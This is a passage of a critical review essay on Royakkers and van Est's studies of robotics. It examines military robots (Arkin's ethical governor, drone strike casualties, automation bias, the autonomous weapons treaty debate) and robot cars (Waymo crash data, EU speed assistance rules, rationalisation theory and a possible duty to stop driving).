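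Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained". Warner and colleagues found grounds for more optimism when they tested a training programme. Officers in one brigade in Iraq showed their soldiers short clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed the choices in them, for 60 to 90 minutes in all. The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

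The study had no control group, and soldiers who have just had ethics training may be less willing to admit misconduct. Combat was the strongest predictor of unethical behaviour, so a period with less fighting could also explain some of the improvement. Still, the training takes only an hour or so of discussion and is available now. A fair comparison would be between Arkin's future robots and soldiers who have had this training.

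### Drone strikes in Pakistan

A more accurate weapon can still kill more civilians if commanders use it more often. Royakkers and van Est illustrate this with American drone strikes in Pakistan, using estimates by the New America Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Nine strikes from 2004 to 2007 killed 100 people, nine of them civilians. The 118 strikes in 2010 killed 800 people, 46 of them civilians.

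The civilian share of the dead fell from 9 per cent in the early period to just under 6 per cent in 2010, and civilian deaths per strike fell from one to 0.39. But the number of strikes rose about thirteenfold, so total civilian deaths rose fivefold. Because the early period covers four years and the later one only one, civilian deaths per year rose twentyfold, from about two to 46.

Other counts give a different result. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, attributes to the United States an October 2006 attack on a religious school in Chenagai that killed about 80 civilians, most of them children. With that attack included, more than 100 civilians died between 2004 and 2007, well over half of all the dead. The Bureau estimates that roughly 90 to 200 civilians died in 2010. On these figures, the fivefold rise between the two periods disappears, although the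 yearly toll still grew several-fold.

Estimates of total civilian deaths also differ. Royakkers and van Est, citing the Bureau, report more than 750 between 2004 and 2013. The Bureau publishes ranges, and its final range, for strikes up to 2018, is 424 to 969. New America estimates 245 to 303 and separately counts deaths it could not classify. Both organisations rely largely on press reports from a region that few outsiders could enter. Official American figures were no more reliable. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them.

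We can't tell from these counts how many people would have died if the United States had sent bombers or troops instead, or had not attacked at all. But the counts do support the review's point that precision is not the same as restraint. Royakkers and van Est add that people in the region saw the strikes as cowardly, which reduced local support for the United States. They quote the Pakistani Taliban commander Baitullah Mehsud, who claimed that each attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, though he had good reason to exaggerate. A person decided to fire in all these strikes, so autonomy did not cause the deaths.

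### From ethical advice to a moral buffer

The review's most original argument is about whether that person remains responsible when a machine gives advice. It focuses on Arkin's "ethical governor", a program he developed with US Army funding. The program translates the laws of war into prohibitions and obligations, checks planned attacks against them and suppresses any that break a rule. In a remote-controlled robot, it could instead warn the operator that the people on the screen appear to be civilians.

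Royakkers and van Est argue that a program that warns operators when an attack is illegal would change how they think, even though it can only object and cannot start an attack. Operators may come to treat the absence of a warning as permission. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, calls such a system a "moral buffer" because it lets people distance themselves from their actions and feel less accountable for them.

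The next step is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. The operator is there to catch the governor's errors, but an operator who has learned to trust it stops looking for them. The operator is then on the loop, watching a decision that the machine has in effect made. Royakkers and van Est conclude that it would be hard to reasonably hold the operator responsible, and they regard responsibility as a basic condition of fighting a just war.

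Royakkers and van Est began this argument in *The Cubicle Warrior* (2010), an article about soldiers who fly armed drones from an office. They argued that the screen already encourages operators to dehumanise the enemy, and that moral software and increasingly fast decisions would detach them further. Arkin offers some support, warning that distance produces "numbed killing" and mentioning operators in Nevada who dropped bombs on Afghanistan and Iraq.

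Recent experiments support the claim about over-reliance. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed people images of enemies and civilians in rapid succession, then asked them to identify one and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. However, the participants were not trained operators, and the task was designed to make them unsure.

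For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. Over-reliance is therefore a real risk, but an army could train its operators against it.

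The step from over-reliance to lost responsibility is weaker. Royakkers and van Est support it with a study by James Detert and colleagues (2008), which they read as showing that people who feel little personal control go along more easily with unethical decisions. Detert and colleagues surveyed 307 American students and measured personality, not the effect of monitoring a machine. Students who believed that chance governs their lives were more inclined to excuse unethical behaviour, but the researchers found no such link for students who believed that powerful other people govern their lives. Believing that others are in control seems closer to the position of someone who defers to a system. Explaining why people go along with a wrong also does not by itself excuse it. A doctor who signs whatever a computer prescribes is negligent, and the same could hold for an operator who had the time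 and information to object.

Royakkers and van Est cite a report in The Intercept in which a former drone operator said that American forces often attacked the location of a mobile phone without confirming who was carrying it. A human operator launched these attacks but had no way to check the target.

Arkin responds that a robot is not a moral agent, so a human must always bear responsibility for its use, as with any other weapon. He would hold scientists, manufacturers, policymakers, commanders and soldiers accountable for violations. This does not settle who is responsible for a particular death, and in 2010 Arkin himself listed clear assignment of responsibility among the unsolved problems.

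### Swarms, proliferation and full autonomy

The review's military forecasts have a mixed record. Royakkers and van Est expected swarms, groups of robots that coordinate their own movements, to become military practice "in a few years' time". Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, and Ukrainian forces later used software that lets a handful of drones divide an attack among themselves. The review was right that militaries would use swarms, but those used in combat have been far smaller than the 120-aircraft swarm in the 2003 American test that the review cites.

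Royakkers and van Est were more clearly right about proliferation. They warned that people could turn commercial robots into weapons and that terrorist groups would acquire them. Islamic State was dropping grenades from shop-bought drones in Iraq by 2017, and Ukraine made around two million drones in 2024, many of them from commercial parts. Cummings's scenario of a small aircraft carrying a biological weapon into a sports stadium has not come true.

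Royakkers and van Est expected no armed ground robots on the battlefield in the short term, and this prediction held for most of a decade. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv attacked a Russian position using only ground robots and drones. They also expected unmanned aircraft to make manned ones obsolete in the medium term, which looks less certain. In 2025, the United States ordered a new manned fighter, the F-47, and tested unmanned jets meant to fly alongside manned fighters.

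Royakkers and van Est accepted the US Air Force's estimate that fully autonomous combat aircraft would arrive around 2050. Whether that is too late depends on how autonomy is defined. Arkin calls a weapon autonomous if it can pick out and attack a target without further human help once a person has given it a task. By that standard, the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, was autonomous long before the review. No aircraft can yet plan and fight a whole campaign alone.

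Royakkers and van Est thought that cost would drive the move from remote-controlled to more autonomous military robots, since remote-controlled ones need crews. The review treats interference with the radio link as a danger of military robots, but in Ukraine jamming has been at least as important a reason to make them more autonomous. Some drones can finish an attack on a target that their pilot has already chosen if jamming cuts the link.

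### A ban or a debate

The three texts by Royakkers and van Est give different advice. In its 2012 summary of the Dutch study, the Rathenau Instituut urged the Dutch government to quickly seek an international ban on autonomous armed robots. It argued that nobody may automate decisions over life and death, and that humanitarian law requires someone to be responsible for an unwanted outcome. The review calls for a broad international debate leading to common legal and ethical principles, along with arms control treaties, export rules and licences for traders. The book's table of contents again includes a ban, with a section titled "Work on an International Ban on Autonomous Armed Robots", followed by others on proliferation and international debate. Technologist quotes Royakkers as calling automated killing "absurd" and saying that people should always make life-and-death decisions.

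Arkin considers a ban premature and probably unenforceable, and recalls that Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139. He supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards. Proof that a robot spares more civilians than soldiers do would be enough to allow it under a moratorium, but not under the ban proposed in 2012, because a machine would still be making the decision.

The debate the review asked for has taken place. Royakkers and van Est describe the informal meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2014 as a start. It led in 2017 to a formal group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's member states told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block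 a text.

Supporters of a treaty have therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2024, 166 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons and three, including Russia, opposed it. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another by 156 votes to five, with the United States joining Russia in voting against. These resolutions are not binding, and no international ban on autonomous weapons was in force at the end of 2026.

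## The seven key characteristics, applied to robot cars

Royakkers and van Est place the debate on armed robots under governance, the last of the seven "key characteristics" they use to compare robots across domains. Their summary table applies these characteristics to seven kinds of robot: household, amusement, sex, elderly care, car, police and military. Cars make a good example because the review contains predictions about them with dates attached, and driverless cars now carry passengers every day.

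| Key characteristic | What it covers | Entry for cars |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trends | What robots can do now and may do later | Progressive automation of driving tasks; autonomous cars in 2030 |
| Expected social gains | What people hope to get from robots | Fewer traffic deaths and severe injuries |
| Robots as information technology | Problems that come with data and networks | Privacy; security |
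| Lifelike appearance | Effects of machines that resemble people or animals | Empty |
| Degree of autonomy | How much control people hand to the machine | Drivers' competence; safety; public trust and acceptance; responsibility; liability |
| Dehumanisation | Loss of human contact, or people becoming objects | Empty |
| Governance | What politicians need to debate and regulate | Transition to smart mobility |

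A car looks like neither a person nor an animal, so passengers are unlikely to mistake it for a friend. They mostly want to reach their destination, and a machine can take them there. By contrast, the table's dehumanisation entry for care robots lists reduced human contact and patients being treated as objects, and the entry for military robots lists operators who can no longer make informed decisions. Engineers could answer most objections to robot cars by building better cars, but a better care robot would not satisfy someone who wants a human nurse.

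Still, an empty cell shows only that the authors entered nothing there. They write that drivers may lose their skills and that many people see the car as an "icon of freedom". Either point could count as a human loss. They expected robot cars to arrive first as taxis, but they don't discuss what would happen to taxi drivers. The police column has nothing under dehumanisation either, although the epilogue warns of "a repressive police force".

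The table also mixes promises with findings. For example, the text contradicts its entry on care robots and staff shortages. The section explaining this row is headed "Expected Social Gains", but the table labels it "Social gains of robotics", which presents expected gains as results. The entry on traffic deaths has the same form, so readers cannot tell from the table that the authors doubt the promise about staff but believe the one about cars.

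The row on long-term trends has a similar problem. It lists the 2030 forecast for cars, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, alongside predictions of a first marriage between a human and a robot and human-like police robots by 2084. The police forecast comes from Noel Sharkey's report *2084: big robot is watching you*, and George Orwell's *1984* may have influenced the choice of year.

### Taxis came first, and in cities

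Royakkers and van Est knew that earlier forecasts had failed. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, the designer Norman Bel Geddes presented a vision of automated motorways, and he later wrote that the cars of 1960 would correct their drivers' faults. In 1958, General Motors demonstrated a car that followed an electric cable buried under a one-mile test road.

Royakkers and van Est expected that by about 2020 cars would drive themselves on motorways while the driver read a book or had breakfast, but not yet in cities, where traffic is more complex. They considered fully autonomous driving unrealistic before 2020, despite predictions by General Motors and Google. They expected it to work by around 2030, probably starting with taxis that people call by phone.

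Royakkers and van Est were right about the taxis. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. In November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

Royakkers and van Est were wrong to expect self-driving cars on motorways before cities. Waymo spent five years carrying the public through cities before it offered passengers motorway trips in California, in November 2025. Private cars did get motorway assistance, but the driver has to stay alert and ready to take over. That makes the systems on general sale "Level 2", according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by IIHS, a road-safety institute that American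 insurers fund. Level 3 cars, which let the driver look away until the system asks for help, are very rare. Waymo's cars are Level 4 and need no supervision under certain conditions. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere in any conditions.

Royakkers and van Est make two different predictions about autonomous cars for 2030. In the section on cars, they estimate that autonomous cars will "function" by around 2030, which happened ten years early if a Level 4 taxi counts. In the conclusion, they call it "not unlikely" that such cars will gradually become common by then, which looks doubtful. Waymo operates in 15 American cities and provides an average of roughly 5,000 rides a day in each (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The World Economic Forum (2025) expects only about 4 per cent of new personal cars sold by 2035 to have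 Level 4 capabilities.

The review also describes a bolder vision, in which researchers at the Free University of Berlin imagined driverless taxis that wait in central car parks and pick up other passengers along the way. They thought Berlin could then manage with a tenth of its cars. Waymo's service is still too small to test this.

### How safe the cars are

The expected gain in safety has the best evidence of anything in the car column. Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's research, estimated in 2010 that autonomous cars could halve the 1.2 million deaths on the world's roads each year. Royakkers and van Est add that human error plays a part in more than 90 per cent of accidents. A computer wouldn't necessarily prevent all of those accidents, because it can make its own errors and other drivers can still hit the car.

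Waymo found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Sataua reports. Researchers at the IIHS made an independent comparison for 2021 to 2024. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor incidents, so the researchers read the crash reports and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

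*Rise of the machines*, the institute's paper on the study, reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. This bears on the argument about human error because a robot car has limited control over the driver behind it.

Thrun's estimate remains plausible but unproven. Electrek points out that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes, so Waymo's crashes may have been milder partly because its cars drove on slower streets. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. Americans average a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about three over the distance Waymo analysed.

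Roadworks have turned out to be the obstacle for Waymo's cars on motorways, although Royakkers and van Est had thought that roads would need little change for robot cars because navigation systems already warned drivers of roadworks. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a motorway south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The company says that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's motorways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless motorway trips across the country for the second time that year.

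On governance, Royakkers and van Est expected regulators to shift their attention from the driver to the car, and suggested that a state might one day make the car pass a test. With the ban, California now requires something close to this, since Waymo must show that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles before they may return. Regulators still lack the figures to judge the industry as a whole, because American companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive. The IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

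Waymo passengers do not drive, so the worry about drivers' competence applies mainly to Level 2 cars, whose drivers supervise the system and are therefore "on the loop". The IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising tires people's attention and that many trust the system too much. This supports the review's claim that assistance makes drivers less alert, but not its claim that they forget how to drive. Waymo has not taken people out of the loop altogether, because remote staff can step in when a car has problems. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's service is "not autonomous driving" for that reason.

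### Talking cars and speed limits

Royakkers and van Est expected cars to depend on one another. On motorways, cars would exchange their speed, position and acceleration by radio and follow each other closely in a "train". Royakkers and van Est thought that autonomous motorway driving would require such communication, and saw it as a useful step towards fully autonomous cars.

Communication between cars has mattered much less than the authors expected. Waymo's cars rely on their own cameras, radar, laser sensors and detailed maps, and do not need messages from other cars. The American government proposed in 2017 to make communication between cars compulsory, but withdrew the plan in 2023. In 2019, the European Union's member states rejected a common technical standard that the Commission had proposed. American researchers had shown that they could take full control of a car, and the authors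 worried that someone could use the links between vehicles to disrupt a whole motorway junction. That fear is less urgent because these links have mattered less than expected, but hackers could still get in through cars' other network connections.

The review's main proposal for saving lives was intelligent speed assistance, which does not require an autonomous car. The system compares a car's speed with the local limit, and in its strictest form stops the driver from exceeding it. Royakkers and van Est suggested that the European Commission could make this form compulsory, although they considered public acceptance "quite low". In 2012, however, the Rathenau Instituut had told politicians that citizens accept such systems and that "the public doesn't want it" was not a valid excuse. The two assessments may differ because people were asked about different versions, since drivers who like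 a warning can still dislike a car that limits their speed.

The EU chose a milder version. A 2019 regulation required speed assistance in new models from July 2022 and in all new cars from July 2024, but manufacturers may use a warning instead of a limiter. Drivers can also override the system or switch it off until they next start the car. The regulation also made automatic emergency braking compulsory, which goes further than the collision warning the review had named as a candidate.

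These rules came too late for the EU's target of halving road deaths between 2010 and 2020, which the review called very ambitious and achievable only with measures such as compulsory driver assistance. Deaths fell by about 23 per cent up to 2019 and, even with less traffic during the pandemic, by only about 36 per cent up to 2020. The EU then set a new target of halving deaths between 2019 and 2030. The authors' scepticism was justified, but it's less clear that the systems they named would have been enough to meet the original target. By their figures, adaptive cruise control and collision warning together could affect at most 5.7 per cent of injury accidents on motorways, and most road deaths in Europe happen on other roads.

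The EU adopted a law making eCall, which alerts the emergency services after a crash, compulsory in new models from 2018. It did so a few weeks after the review appeared, but Royakkers and van Est reported that the Commission had already made the system compulsory. They feared that governments would use it to track or fine drivers, and pointed to cameras that Amsterdam had installed to catch polluting lorries and later used to find people with unpaid fines. The law forbids constant tracking through eCall in normal use, which meets their objection as long as politicians don't change that rule.

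### Rationalisation and its limits

The theory behind the table helps explain the two empty cells in the car column. The sociologist Max Weber argued in the early twentieth century that a belief in efficiency and control had come to dominate Western life, with bureaucracy as the model. George Ritzer updated this argument, using the fast-food restaurant as the model. In *Robotisation as Rationalisation*, van Est and Royakkers name four values that drive this process of rationalisation: efficiency, predictability, calculability and control through technology that replaces human judgement. They see replacing people with robots as the ultimate form of rationalisation, because people are a major source of uncertainty.

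In car factories, craftsmen once controlled production. Managers then divided the work into simple steps, engineers mechanised those steps, and robots could eventually take them over. Ritzer argues that people who already work like robots are easy to replace with robots.

Weber also saw that rational systems can defeat their own purpose, as when a bureaucracy has so many rules that it becomes inefficient. In Ritzer's example, fast food makes it easier for families to stop eating together, and families that no longer eat together buy more fast food. Van Est and Royakkers report fears of the same vicious circle with companion and sex robots, where people who withdraw from one another would want more robots.

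Road traffic went through much of this process long before robots, with lanes, signs, traffic lights and driving tests that make strangers predictable to one another. Royakkers and van Est expected robot cars to start on motorways, the most orderly roads, which fits their theory that robots need surroundings adapted to them. Waymo's success in San Francisco counts against a strict version of that theory, although the company prepared by mapping the city in detail. Its failures at roadworks fit the theory better, because roadworks disrupt the motorway's usual order.

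In the epilogue, Royakkers and van Est set a limit to rationalisation by distinguishing "hard" from "soft" tasks. A nurse's hard tasks include washing and feeding a patient, while offering a kind word is a soft one. Police officers enforce the law and also help the public. Soldiers have to win the war as well as people's "hearts and minds". Robots can take part in the hard, functional tasks, as long as the soft side survives. Royakkers and van Est give no example from traffic, presumably because driving has few soft tasks, although a taxi driver may chat or carry a suitcase.

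Relying on this distinction is risky because nurses often speak kindly to patients while washing them. A manager who gives the washing to a robot may remove the conversation too. According to the review, dividing work into separate tasks is also what allowed robots into car factories.

### A duty to stop driving?

Royakkers and van Est extend Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk from soldiers to drivers and prostitutes. They ask whether we are obliged to replace human drivers gradually if robots cause far fewer severe accidents, and whether the degrading conditions in prostitution create a similar obligation if sex robots become a reasonable alternative. They leave both questions open. This extension is in tension with the epilogue, where they write that, even where a robot does something better, "it could still be better that the human continues to do it less well". There they defend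 a right to make one's own decisions and mistakes, and warn of "technological paternalism".

For driving, the duty would mean phasing out human drivers wherever robot cars are clearly safer, while the right to make mistakes would let anyone with a licence keep driving.

Strawser's principle does not fit motorists well, because it concerns a commander who orders someone else into danger, and most motorists choose their own risk. The danger to pedestrians, cyclists and passengers is a stronger reason for a duty to use robot cars. It also weakens the right to make mistakes on the road. The epilogue's example of that right is bringing up children, which Royakkers and van Est think people must do themselves even if robots become better at it. Parents' mistakes also harm someone else, but a child needs the parent as well as the upbringing, whereas a pedestrian gains nothing from having a person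 at the wheel.

Prostitution is a harder case. A woman forced into sex work by traffickers loses nothing she wants if a robot replaces her, but someone who chose the work would lose her income and might reasonably call the replacement paternalism.

The 2016 essay is of some help here, although it does not discuss driving. In it, Van Est and Royakkers argue that robots can humanise as well as dehumanise. Since 2004, robot jockeys have replaced children in camel races in several Gulf states. Traffickers had often kidnapped these children from poorer countries such as Sudan and Pakistan, and the children were treated very badly. Van Est and Royakkers write that there may even be a moral obligation to use robots in such cases, but they would not allow robots to bring up children or look after the elderly.

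This suggests reconciling the two ideas by using robots where the work harms people and keeping people where human contact is part of what the work provides. By that test, driving mostly falls in the first group, with camel racing. But the essay has no rule for mixed cases. It rules out robots that take care of the elderly, yet welcomes robots that help people shower or use the toilet. It ends by calling for a search for common moral principles and criteria, but proposes none.

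The test also leaves out freedom, which was Weber's main concern. A ban on human driving would take away a choice even if people lost no human contact. In the preface to their Dutch study, Royakkers and colleagues ask a more modest question, which avoids some of this conflict. They ask whether we are obliged, as in Sweden, to make traffic as safe as the best available technology allows. Speed limiters and automatic brakes could achieve much of that while leaving a person at the wheel. They would still restrict drivers, but the authors were already leaning towards compulsory speed limiters in the review.

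The evidence from Waymo does not yet support a general duty to stop driving. It covers some streets in some cities, and most motorists could not buy a car like Waymo's. The cars are also compared with all human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones, so replacing a sober driver in a car with automatic brakes would prevent fewer crashes than the comparison suggests.

People also disagree about how safe robot cars need to be. In GHSA's statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state road-safety offices, complains that people expect robot cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Reimer told Sataua that the cars must be "magnitudes safer" than people to spread. With 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, Waymo's cars are between five and six times safer by that measure.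 This falls short of Reimer's standard but could already meet the review's condition for a duty on the streets where the cars operate.
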